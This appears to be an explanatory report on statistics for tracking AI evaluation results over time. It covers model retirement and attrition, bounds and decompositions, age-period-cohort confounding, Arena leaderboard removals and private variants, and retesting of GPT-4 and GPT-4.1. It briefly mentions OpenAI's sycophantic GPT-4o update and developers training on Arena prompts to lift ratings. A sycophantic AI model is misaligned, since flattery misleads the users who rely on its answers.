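Survey researchers can draw a refreshment sample, a new random sample from the original population, and interview it at the same time as the remaining members. If the new sample has an average income of $50,000 and the remaining members $60,000, the gap suggests that people with lower incomes were more likely to leave. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 1998) showed that refreshment samples can be used to estimate some models in which data are missing not at random, without strong assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

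The method still depends on the assumption that the effects of old and new values add up on a suitable scale. In a panel with two rounds, the chance of staying may depend on a person's income in both rounds, but the method can't accommodate a rule under which people leave only if a high income is followed by a low one. *Nonignorable Attrition in Multi-Period Panels With Refreshment Samples* (Hoonhout and Ridder, 2019) extends the approach to longer panels. It describes the original two-period model as just identified, meaning that the data are just enough to estimate the model, with nothing left over to test its assumptions.

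Some surveys routinely produce refreshment samples by starting a new group of participants while still following earlier groups. But few analysts use these samples to correct for attrition, and according to *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, most ignore the problem and analyse only the people who completed every round.

A survey can replace people who stop answering with a refreshment sample, a new draw from the same population that can include the kind of people who tend to drop out. Newly released AI models fill the empty places in a panel, but they aren't a refreshment sample because they come from a different population. Once a provider retires a model, no outside tester can use it, so a new sample of the models that existed in January can't include it.

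The method can still help if a model left one panel without being retired everywhere. For example, Google has closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users, but a laboratory that already uses them could test a random selection of them for a laboratory without access. Someone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model could do the same. For retired closed models, the provider would have to run the new test on the weights it has kept.

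### Worst-case bounds

Without a credible assumption about the missing models, a tester can still calculate the range that must contain the true average, using an approach the economist Charles Manski developed. In the example with four models, three have left and the survivor misbehaves in 20% of runs. If the other three would never have misbehaved, the average for all four is (20 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 5%. If they would have misbehaved in every run, it is (20 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4, or 80%.

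The mean of the four therefore lies between 5% and 80%. The range is 75 percentage points wide, which equals the share of models that are missing, and testing the survivor more thoroughly won't narrow it. Since the January average was 35%, the change could be anywhere from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 45.

Additional assumptions narrow the range, and the tester can state each one. The missing models scored 30%, 40% and 50% in January. If the test is the same in June and the tester assumes that none of their scores would have changed by more than five points, the average lies between 31.25% and 38.75%. The five-point assumption is reasonable for snapshots with fixed weights, but not for model names whose underlying model the provider can change.

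If the June test is new, old scores are less informative. If the tester still assumes that each retired model would have misbehaved at least as often on the June test as on the old one, the lower bound rises from 5% to 35%, but the upper bound stays at 80%. Bounds also require a score with a minimum and a maximum. METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, has no maximum, so the average has no upper bound when a model is missing.

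In *Bounding the Effects of Social Experiments*, Grogger (2013) applies bounds to a form of attrition that is easy to overlook. When participants in a social experiment move to another state, the original state's records show their earnings and benefits as zero. An AI test can create the same error if its software counts a failed request as an answer without misbehaviour. A retired model would then appear to have stopped misbehaving. Testers can avoid this by recording failed requests as missing.

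### How model panels differ from human ones

AI models are easier to study than people in one respect. A person's income can change after they leave a survey, but a retired snapshot's last score stays valid as long as the test does. Researchers therefore need most of these remedies only if the test changes or the provider can change the model offered under the same name.

But a retired model usually leaves a much thinner record than a closed fund. Funds publish their returns whether or not anyone is studying them, so Elton and colleagues could reconstruct the histories of funds that had disappeared. A model has an honesty score only if someone tested it for honesty while it was available.

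Statistical theory for panels also generally assumes a large number of independent units, but AI models are few, and those from one developer often share training data and methods. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent units as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of units, m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Thirty models in six families of five, with a correlation of 0.6 within families, provide about as much information about the average as nine independent models.

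Exits aren't independent either. The host in Sarkar's study withdrew ten models on only two dates. An analysis that treats these as ten separate decisions will overstate how much is known about why models leave.

Correcting for exits also doesn't correct for selection at entry, which can make an average just as unrepresentative. Hausman and Wise give an example from the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine. In areas where researchers gave some children a placebo, the polio rate was 81 per 100,000 among those who received it, but 54 among children who weren't inoculated. The placebo presumably didn't cause polio, so children whose parents agreed to take part were apparently already at higher risk. The placebo group still allowed a fair test of the vaccine, but its polio rate was a poor estimate of the rate among all children.

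## Splitting an average into stayers, newcomers and leavers

A tester with scores from two rounds can work out how much the departure of models changed the average, even without knowing why they left. Economists do the same calculation for firms. An industry's average productivity can rise because existing firms improve, productive firms open or unproductive ones close. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) divides the total change into these parts.

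Applied to models, their method sorts a panel into stayers, which took part in both rounds, leavers, which took part only in the first, and newcomers, which took part only in the second. Let S, L and N be the average scores of these groups, with 1 or 2 for the round. Let p be the leavers' share of the first round and q the newcomers' share of the second. The overall averages are then:

Average_1 = (1 − p)S_1 + pL_1 = S_1 + p(L_1 − S_1)

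Average_2 = (1 − q)S_2 + qN_2 = S_2 + q(N_2 − S_2)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the decomposition:

Change = (S_2 − S_1) + q(N_2 − S_2) + p(S_1 − L_1)

Suppose that ten models misbehave in 28% of test runs on average. Six of them average 20%, and the other four, which average 40%, leave before the second round. In that round the six stayers average 22% and four newcomers average 15%, so the overall average is 19.2%. The fall of 8.8 percentage points has three parts:

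- stayers: 22 − 20 = +2.0
- newcomers: 0.4 × (15 − 22) = −2.8
- leavers: 0.4 × (20 − 40) = −8.0

Average misbehaviour fell by almost a third even though the surviving models got worse. The composition effect is −10.8 points, and about three quarters of it comes from models leaving.

The stayers' part is the two-point rise the tester would have seen if no models had entered or left. Without the newcomers, the second average would have been 22% instead of 19.2%. If the four leavers had been missing from the start, the first average would have been 20% instead of 28%. The leavers' part uses only their first-round scores, so the tester doesn't have to guess how they would have behaved later.

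If a stricter judge adds two points to every model's rate in the second round, the whole shift appears in the stayers' part, because it cancels out of the gap between newcomers and stayers. When the stayers are snapshots with fixed weights, a two-point rise is more likely to come from the test than from the models. The decomposition also leaves out any model that arrives and leaves between the two rounds, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o could have done.

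### The level used for comparison

Two older methods compare every group with a single reference level. Griliches and Regev use the mean of the two overall averages, which is 23.6% in the example, and Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan use the first overall average, 28%. The total is the same under all three methods, but the parts differ:

| Reference level | Stayers | Newcomers | Leavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
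| Stayers in the same round | +2.0 | −2.8 | −8.0 | −8.8 |
| Mean of both overall averages | +1.2 | −3.4 | −6.6 | −8.8 |
| First overall average | +1.2 | −5.2 | −4.8 | −8.8 |

Melitz and Polanec argue that newcomers should count as an improvement only if they do better than the stayers in the same round. Newcomers appear to matter more than leavers when the reference is the first overall average, but that method compares the newcomers' 15% with an average that includes four models no longer in the panel.

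They support this with a thought experiment in which all firms are identical and grow at the same rate, while some close and others like them open. Growth would be the same without any turnover, so none of it should be attributed to entry and exit. The older methods nevertheless attribute part of it to turnover, because they compare new firms with an out-of-date reference level. In an AI panel, a judge that becomes stricter could have the same effect, making new models identical to the stayers seem to have helped raise the misbehaviour rate.

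The choice of reference can reverse the sign of a result. In Slovenian manufacturing, 1,903 firms opened and 1,191 closed between 1995 and 2000, while value added per worker rose by 50.3 log points (close to percentages for small changes). New firms contributed +9.9 points when compared with the first-year average, but −2.3 when compared with surviving firms in the same year, because they were less productive than those survivors. A tester who wants to know whether new models behave better than the ones already available needs the second comparison.

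### Weighting by use

The shares in the formula can be shares of users or conversations instead of models, and the answer may then change. Suppose the four leavers in the example had only 5% of all use in the first round, and the four newcomers attract 60% in the second. If use is spread evenly within each group, the average falls from 21% to 17.8%. The stayers still contribute +2.0 points, but the newcomers now contribute −4.2 and the leavers only −1.0. Most of the fall now comes from new releases, whereas it came from retirements when every model counted equally.

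Users can also move between the stayers. Suppose that three of the six misbehave in 12% of runs and three in 28%, with use split evenly between the two groups. Each model's rate then rises by two percentage points, but the better three's share of use grows to 90%. The misbehaviour rate across all use of these models falls from 20% to 15.6%, even though every model got worse.

Melitz and Polanec separate these effects by dividing the stayers' part into the change in their unweighted average (+2.0 points here) and the change in the covariance between use and misbehaviour (−6.4 points). The covariance measures how far use is concentrated on the better models. In Slovenia, the movement of workers towards more productive surviving firms accounted for about 12 of the 50 points, more than twice as much as under the older methods.

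### Matched-model and hedonic price indexes

Statistical agencies face the same problem when they measure the prices of products that manufacturers keep replacing. A matched-model index averages the price changes of products on sale at both dates, which corresponds to the stayers' part of the decomposition. For a hedonic index, statisticians regress prices on characteristics such as a computer's speed and memory. This lets them estimate how the price of a given set of characteristics has changed, even if no machine with exactly that set is still on sale.

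Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport (1993), in *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, found three different rates of price decline in one unbalanced panel of computers sold between 1989 and 1992. The average price fell by about 11% a year, the matched-model index by about 19%, and the hedonic indexes by about 30% on average. The average price fell most slowly because the typical machine was improving, with almost four times as much memory in 1992 as in 1989. The matched-model index excluded most of the market because only 14 of the 630 computers on sale in 1992 had an identical counterpart from the year before.

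Products that disappear can also bias matched-model indexes. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, explains that computers tend to leave the market when better ones have reduced their value, so the machines still on sale a year later are disproportionately those whose prices held up. About 85% of models disappeared each year. The matched indexes showed almost no price change between 1995 and 1999, while the hedonic index fell by 15–19% a year on average. The hedonic result hardly depended on which minor characteristics the regression included.

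The bias was worst when the technology changed fastest. In 1998, when Intel's Pentium II chip became dominant, 92% of the older machines disappeared. Those that remained were often early Pentium II models whose prices and sales had risen. One standard matched index therefore rose in the year when hedonic prices fell fastest.

To reduce this bias, Pakes proposes using actual price changes for products still on sale and hedonic estimates for those no longer sold. A tester could similarly estimate a retired model's score on a new test from its size, release date and earlier scores. As with weighting, though, models that match on these can still differ in honesty.

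An old computer loses value when a faster one appears, but a retired snapshot's score remains valid on an unchanged test. The bias Pakes found is therefore a closer analogy for models that providers update under the same name than for fixed snapshots.

### An index for AI prices

A matched index can mislead even if no product leaves, because it ignores the difference in quality between new products and old ones. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculated a matched-model index and a hedonic index, which adjusts for scores on capability benchmarks, for AI models sold through APIs between January 2025 and July 2026. The matched-model index of price per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) fell by 7% a year, while the hedonic index fell by 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%).

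The hedonic regression leads to a decomposition of its own:

Change in quality-adjusted log price = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Here β is the difference in log price associated with one extra unit of capability. The average list price rose slightly over the period, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from the rising capability of the models on sale. Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Listings that had also been priced the month before barely moved the index in those months.

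A change of data source also created an artificial composition effect in Zhu's data. Prices up to July 2026 came from archived web pages, but those for August came from live ones. As a result, 286 of July's 295 listings disappeared from the data and 233 of August's 242 were new. Including August raises the estimated fall in prices from 40% to 52% a year, but the median change among the 203 models with prices in both months was zero. Zhu's first version included August, and the revised version ends in July. A matched comparison is a poor measure of technological progress in this market, but it was a good way to check whether a sudden fall was real.

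The adjustment also depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.998), but the main estimate dropped from 40% to 29% a year and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Splitting an average into stayers, newcomers and leavers also relies on the distances between scores, so two tests that rank models identically can give different splits.

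For 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by tokens used increased the annual fall in the hedonic index from 86% to 95% (1.94 to 3.07 in logs). The matched index for the same models rose whether or not Zhu weighted it.

### Release date, age and date of measurement

The decomposition divides a change between groups of models but doesn't explain the change within each group. Three factors could matter. A model's release date matters because it reflects the training methods of its time. Its age, the time since its release, matters if the provider keeps modifying it or its knowledge goes out of date. The date of measurement matters if the judge or the test changes. Demographers call these cohort, age and period effects.

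Demographers also recognised the composition effect early. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, credit Norman Ryder with observing in 1965 that a society can change greatly through births and deaths even if no individual changes.

The three effects are hard to separate because the date of measurement always equals the release date plus the age. Suppose that misbehaviour changes by r points for each later release year, g for each year of age and d for each later year of measurement:

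Rate = constant + r × release + g × age + d × date

Testing one model again a year later changes both its age and the date, so the difference is g + d. Testing two models on the same day, one released a year after the other, gives r − g, because the newer model is also a year younger. Suppose that the first difference is +2 points and the second is −5. At least three explanations fit both results:

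| Explanation | r | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| New releases behave better, and the judge gets stricter | −5 | 0 | +2 |
| New releases behave better, and models get worse with age | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| New releases are no better, models get worse with age, and the judge gets more lenient | 0 | +5 | −3 |

Comparing models at the same age, such as each year's new releases in their first month, doesn't help. It gives r + d = −3, the sum of the other two results.

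Adding any number to r and g and subtracting it from d leaves every predicted score unchanged, as *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows. More models or rounds of the same kind can't fix this. Comparing fits can't fix it either, because *Price Indexes for Microcomputers* (Berndt and Griliches, 1993) shows that the fit is exactly the same whichever two of the three variables are included as straight-line trends.

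Only the straight-line trends have this problem. Fosse and Winship stress that departures from those trends can be identified from the data. If misbehaviour jumps by ten points in one round for models of every age and release date, then returns to trend in the next, the tester can attribute the jump to that round.

### Assumptions and measurements that separate them

Researchers usually separate the trends by assuming that one of them is zero, often without saying so. A tester has good reason to assume that age has no effect on a snapshot's results on a fixed set of questions, but not to assume the same for an identifier that can change. Setting g to zero in the example gives the first explanation, in which new releases actually behave better.

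A less obvious assumption is that two neighbouring groups are equal, for example that models released in the first and second halves of 2024 behave alike. This seemingly harmless assumption determines all three trends. If the two groups differ by one point, the estimated trend is wrong by one point per half-year, or ten points over five years.

Some statistical methods make such a choice automatically. A popular hierarchical model, which treats period and cohort effects as random, tends to set the cohort trend close to zero. Fosse and Winship show this with survey data on trust, party affiliation and vocabulary. For AI models, this would mean assuming that new releases are neither better nor worse than old ones, which is usually the very assumption researchers want to test.

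A tester can also measure one of the effects directly by saving a copy of an open-weight model and running it in every round with the same software and settings. The copy stays the same, so any change in its score comes from the test. If its rate rises by 1.5 points in the example, then d is 1.5, which makes g 0.5 and r −4.5. This works only if the changes in the test affect the saved model and the others equally. If only the judge has changed, the tester can regrade old answers with the new judge to measure the difference without running any model again.

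Without such a measurement, a range for the effect of age may be enough. If the tester assumes that ageing adds between zero and one point a year, d must lie between 1 and 2, and r between −5 and −4. Newer releases behave better throughout this range, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact effect of age.

Survivorship can look like an effect of age even when the arithmetic is sound. Berndt and colleagues found that in 1992, two-year-old desktop computers had list prices about 41% higher than new ones of the same brand and recorded specifications. Age itself is unlikely to have made them more valuable. One explanation they offer for such differences is "survival of the fittest", in which the older models that remained on sale may have had advantages missing from the data, such as better compatibility or service. Old AI models may likewise seem to behave better than their age would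 suggest if providers have already withdrawn the worst of them. Following each model over time, as the fixed-effects method does, keeps lasting differences between models from looking like an effect of age.

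## Leaderboards that compare models with one another

A model's misbehaviour rate doesn't depend on which other models are tested, but some of the best-known rankings of AI models use relative scores. On the Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), visitors write prompts and vote between two unnamed models, and these votes determine each model's rating. A model's rating can therefore change when the models it is compared with change.

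### From votes to ratings

The Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each AI model i has a strength β_i, and its chance of beating model j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Software finds the model strengths that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* converts each strength β to Arena points with the formula 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. On this scale, a model wins 64% of its battles against an opponent 100 points below it and 76% against one 200 points below.

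The method can also compare models that were never paired in a battle. Suppose model R was retired before model N was added, but both were paired with model S. If R beat S in 64% of battles and N beat S in 76%, then R is rated 100 points above S and N 200 points above it. The formula predicts that N would beat R 64% of the time. S makes this comparison possible, much as shared questions do on an ordinary benchmark.

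Models that have left a leaderboard still affect the ratings of current ones. If a departed model, R, usually lost to current model S but usually beat current model T, R's old battles are evidence that S is stronger than T. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that battles with models no longer on the leaderboard still count because they make the other scores more precise.

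Until December 2023, the Arena used Elo, a rating system from chess that updates both players' ratings after each game. Elo gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. The Arena then switched to Bradley–Terry, which ignores the order of the battles and assumes that each model stays the same. To fit this assumption better, the research group LMSYS also began rating different snapshots of GPT-4 separately when it announced the switch in *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

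### Constant tasks and connected battles

Comparing two models through a shared opponent works only if the tasks stay broadly the same. If model S beat model R at poetry and model N beat S at coding, the votes don't show whether N would beat R at either.

These leaderboards also require enough battles between different groups of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a 1957 result by the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr., under which at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other, however the models are split into two groups. If the two groups never met, adding 100 points to every model in one group would fit the votes equally well, so the votes don't determine the gap between the groups. If one group won every battle against the other, a wider gap always fits better, so the estimated gap grows without limit. The Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so one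 tie between the groups is enough to prevent both problems.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that the Arena removed so many models that it put both requirements at risk. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper counts 205 of 243 public models as silently removed, meaning that the Arena cut their chance of appearing in a battle to almost zero without announcing it. The Arena's official list of removed models had only 47 names. The paper puts the removal rate at 87.8% for open-weight models, 89% for open-source models (those with more permissive licences) and 80% for proprietary ones.

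The figure of 205 seems to include officially listed models. The article's appendix gives separate percentages for official and silent removals, and their total matches 205 only if both kinds count, which would make about 167 of the removals silent. Judging by the appendix, the main text also appears to swap the nearly identical rates for open-weight and open-source models. Overall, 84% of the models had almost stopped collecting votes, by the article's threshold of an average of ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025.

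### A simulation with four models

To show how removal can distort a ranking, the researchers simulated 2,000 battles between four imaginary models. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on one kind of task and the rest mostly on another. In one version all four models took part throughout, and in the other, model D left halfway. The researchers set these win rates, shown here with a tie as half a win:

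| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

Removing D lowered A and D in the final ranking and raised B and C, although no model had changed. B and C usually beat D on Task 1 but lose to it on Task 2. Because D was removed early, B and C kept their wins and avoided the later losses, while A missed a series of easy wins against D.

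In a simplified calculation where each half uses only one task and spreads its battles evenly over the available pairs, the ranking is A, B, D, C with all four models present and B, A, C, D after D is removed.

The article treats the ranking without removal as the true one, but that ranking averages over old and new tasks. On Task 2 alone, the order would be A, D, B, C. Someone who mainly needs Task 2 would want D in second place, but the ranking after removal puts D last.

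### A simulation with too few connections

The researchers also simulated seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450. When any two models could meet, 2,000 battles were enough to recover the true order, but the four weakest models came out in the wrong order when only certain pairs could meet.

If no battles link two groups of models, the software may still give every model a rating, but the gap between the groups will depend on the software's settings rather than on votes. More often, the groups are linked, but weakly. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 347/√n points after n battles, or 11 points after 1,000. If the two models are linked only through one shared opponent, and each has fought it 1,000 times, the standard error rises to about 16 points. With a chain of ten links of 1,000 battles each, it rises to 35. A model that left long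 ago may be connected to the newest ones mainly through such chains, although many parallel chains would reduce the error.

### What the simulations can prove

The simulations prove that removing an unchanged model can reorder the rest and missing connections can produce a wrong ranking. They can't show whether the Arena's actual ranking was wrong, or by how much, because the researchers chose the win rates and which models could meet. Few real models are likely to go from losing 90% of their battles against an opponent to winning 80% when the task changes.

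There is good evidence that the Arena's tasks changed. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that left in 2023 therefore has a rating based mostly on English prompts. The effect on the ranking depends on how much models' relative strengths differ between languages, which the simulation doesn't measure.

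The evidence that connections broke is weaker. The article says only that the Arena's battles could become disconnected. The Arena's 2025 policy kept each listed model available for at least two weeks and favoured new models until they had 3,000 votes, so there was usually time for battles between old and new models. A complete break would require the Arena to replace all its models at once, or one group of models to win every battle against another group.

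The Arena once retested a model it had retired. After OpenAI's API switched from the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 to the June one, the Arena retired the older snapshot, which ended up with a rating of 1201, compared with 1152 for its successor. LMSYS suspected that visitors' prompts had changed, or that the older snapshot had an unfair advantage because it had never faced later models. So LMSYS brought it back, and after about 1,000 new votes described its performance as "still robust". The snapshot's high rating apparently didn't depend on its early retirement, though this evidence covers only one model and a few months.

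Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also used real votes, from 57,477 battles between 64 Arena models. They found that deleting an influential model could reorder many of the others. They deleted all of the model's battles, but the Arena keeps the old ones when it retires a model. Their result shows how much the ratings can depend on one model's record, but it doesn't show what happens when that model stops collecting votes.

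The same study found that deleting five carefully chosen votes changed which model ranked first, while deleting votes at random barely affected the order. Across the datasets that Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied, giving the overtaking model a statistically clear lead took on average 13 times as many changes. Many small differences in rank are therefore fragile even without retirements.

A more direct test would calculate the ratings of current models twice, once from all votes and once only from recent battles between current models. LMArena has published its rating code, so outsiders could run this test on any period for which they have the votes.

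### Private variants and identical models

Companies can test unreleased models on the Arena under code names. Between January and March 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, mostly by asking the anonymous models who had made them. Meta tested its variants just before releasing Llama 4. A company could publish only the best variant's score.

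Picking the highest of several noisy scores selects partly for luck. The article estimates the expected gain from testing N identical variants as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error of one rating. With 3,000 votes per variant, σ is about 6.3 points, so the formula gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 variants. This is an upper bound, and the exact expected gain for 50 normally distributed scores is about 2.25σ, or 14 points.

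The expected gain is larger if the variants differ in quality. In the article's example, their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the calculated gain from 50 variants is about 56 points. The article treats this entire gain as bias, but most of it is real. True differences account for 400 of the roughly 440 units of variance (20² out of 20² + 6.3²), so about 91% of the winner's lead over the average variant should persist in new votes, provided that the company releases the variant it tested.

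The researchers also tried private testing. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The 95% confidence intervals extended about 20 points either way, so a gap of at least 17 points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to explain by chance, but these two models were not identical.

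Given the results for the identical copies, a 17-point fall in a model's score between two dates is weak evidence that the model has changed, if the number of votes is similar.

Developers can also improve their models' ratings by training on the Arena's prompts. The researchers trained three versions of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena battles. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. The extra Arena data did not improve results on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Some of the rise in ratings from one release cohort to the next could therefore come from training for the Arena.

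### The Arena's reply and later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of these effects. It puts the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes and argues that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It objects that the much larger gains in the article's simulation depend on a spread in quality that the researchers chose. It also points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human voters.

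The reply is mostly persuasive on these points, at least for variants of similar quality. But in the reply, LMArena didn't dispute the number of removed models. It promised instead to explain removals more clearly and mark which models it had retired.

In a policy dated May 27, 2025, LMArena (2025) committed to keeping a public list of models retired from battles, starting on June 15. The policy also lets LMArena remove a model from the leaderboard one month after it becomes unavailable to the public. Later that year, LMArena began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until the models had collected enough votes after release.

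Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) keeps the public list but replaces the old numerical thresholds for removal with looser examples, such as the arrival of a newer model in the same series. Readers can see which models Arena has removed, but they can't predict removals from the rules.

In July 2025, the Arena also began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear, partly because retired models can't collect new votes. According to the 2026 policy, the scores "remain unbiased" because of this reweighting, however the Arena chooses which models meet.

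That claim is too strong if the tasks change after a model has left. In the four-model simulation, D has few or no battles on Task 2 when it leaves early, and reweighting, like inverse-probability weighting, can't make up for data that don't exist.

### When an unchanged model's rating falls

On May 14, 2026, the software developer mayerwin (2026) posted *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart of rating histories, on the forum Hacker News. The developer wanted to check the common impression that AI models get worse a few weeks after launch. The website's stated aim was to expose "hidden nerfing", gamers' slang for secretly weakening something, and it labelled downward trends as degradation. The chart has one line for each company, which follows that company's highest-rated flagship model.

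Commenters objected that an old model's rating falls when stronger models arrive, even if the old model stays the same. Whether this happens depends on the rating system. Under Elo, the winner of a battle takes points from the loser, so a strong newcomer that starts with too low a rating lowers the ratings of the models it beats until its own rating reflects its strength.

The votes in a Bradley–Terry leaderboard determine only the gaps between models' ratings, so someone has to choose where the scale begins. As a result, a newcomer can shift every existing model's rating without changing the gaps between them. Suppose the software sets the average rating to 1000 and four models have ratings of 1100, 1050, 950 and 900. A newcomer arrives that is 200 points better than the best of them. The average would now be 1060, so the software subtracts 60 points from every model. The former leader drops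 from 1100 to 1040, although the model itself hasn't changed.

A new model can't shift the whole scale if the software always gives one particular model, the anchor, the same rating. One commenter in mayerwin's discussion thread recalled that the Arena fixed Mixtral-8x7B, an older open-weight model, at 1114 points. Another pointed out that the other lines on the chart hadn't dropped when Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived in June 2025, as expected with a fixed anchor. The critics were therefore wrong to suggest that every old rating must fall.

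But an anchor doesn't keep the tasks constant. Suppose the anchor has a rating of 1000 and an unchanged model beats it in 76% of battles, which gives the model a rating of 1200. Visitors then start asking more coding questions, on which the model beats the anchor only 64% of the time. Once half the votes are on coding questions, the model's overall win rate falls to 70% and its rating falls to 1147.

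The rating can fall by the same amount when the model itself gets worse. If the tasks stay the same but an update reduces the model's win rate from 76% to 64%, the combined win rate is also 70% once there are as many new votes as old ones, and the rating is again 1147. The model now performs at a level of 1100, but because the old votes still count, the rating shows only about half of the decline. Someone who sees only the two ratings can't tell whether the questions or the model changed.

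The anchor model can create a similar problem. If it has left the Arena, its record doesn't include newer kinds of prompts, so current models are compared with its performance on old ones. Fixing the anchor's rating keeps the scale in place but doesn't show how the anchor would perform today.

Changes in the Arena's methods can also shift old ratings. On May 12, 2026, two days before mayerwin's post, the Arena began counting votes from a new source, where prompts were longer, harder and more often about coding. It also planned to add votes from that source from previous months, and warned that some scores would shift slightly. In July, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. A chart built from each day's published ratings would show these revisions as if the models had changed.

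The chart's design adds a composition effect, because each line follows whichever of a company's flagship models has the highest rating at the time. A line could drop if the Arena removed that model from the leaderboard. Choosing the highest rating also favours models that were lucky in their early votes. Their ratings will tend to fall as more votes arrive, as will those of models that a company picked from many private variants. Some decline after launch is therefore likely even if nobody has weakened a model.

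In the discussion, mayerwin accepted that relative ratings were "definitely a limitation" and added that they would not show a decline shared by all models. The developer had found no historical record of repeated benchmark tests and called the Arena's data "the least imperfect proxy" available. According to the website, the Arena also mostly tests models through APIs, while consumer apps may add system prompts and safety filters or use cheaper versions of a model. The chart could therefore fail to show a real decline in the apps.

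One critic suggested following the results between the same two models over time and ignoring newly added models. That avoids most composition effects, but the visitors' prompts can still change. The critic also suggested repeatedly running a fixed set of tasks on the same model with the same software.

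## The same model name tested twice

Testing the same model name twice removes the composition effect, but a difference between the two scores can still have several causes. The provider may have changed the model or the software that serves it, the tester may have changed the test, or the answers may have varied by chance.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) made such comparisons well known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and found large differences in mathematics, coding and answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI had not explained what it had changed.

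Some of these differences were in format rather than ability. The share of GPT-4's coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test ran each answer as written. In the original mathematics test, which asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would seem to lose almost all its ability. In a revised test with as many composite numbers as primes, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is still a large drop but only about a third of the original one.

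Chance can't explain a drop of that size. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), Chen and colleagues also reported that the same version gave inconsistent answers when asked again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

### An investment test repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on one identifier over a full year. Each request told a model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch and decide whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins, and the university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 resulting founder profiles 25 times, which took 5,400 calls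 per run.

Facchini tested four models on September 14, 2025. A year later, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired the November 2024 version of Mistral Large, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available, as a dated snapshot. Facchini tested it again on September 14, 2026, and once more five weeks later. The study used 248,400 calls over 13 months, but the one-year comparison of GPT-4.1 used 10,800 of them. Most of the rest come from October 2026, when six models each judged six different pitches.

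In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more than other founders, about 14% of its average investment. In September 2026 the premium was 12,966 euros, or about 11%. Measured in standard deviations of the amounts, it fell from 0.47 to 0.37. The premium for American universities dropped from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while the premiums for British and Chinese universities hardly changed. Other effects changed more. In 2025 the model favoured French names over white American names by 0.30 standard deviations, but a year later it no longer favoured them.

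These changes are less certain than the number of calls suggests, because the study used only 36 founder names, and calls with the same name aren't independent evidence about how the model treats other names. The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant if each call counts as independent. When the names are the units, neither that fall nor any other single change is significant after correction for testing nine effects, but a joint test of all nine is (p = 0.005). There is thus good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence about which effects did. Further tests ruled out a change as large as 0.20 standard deviations in the elite premium.

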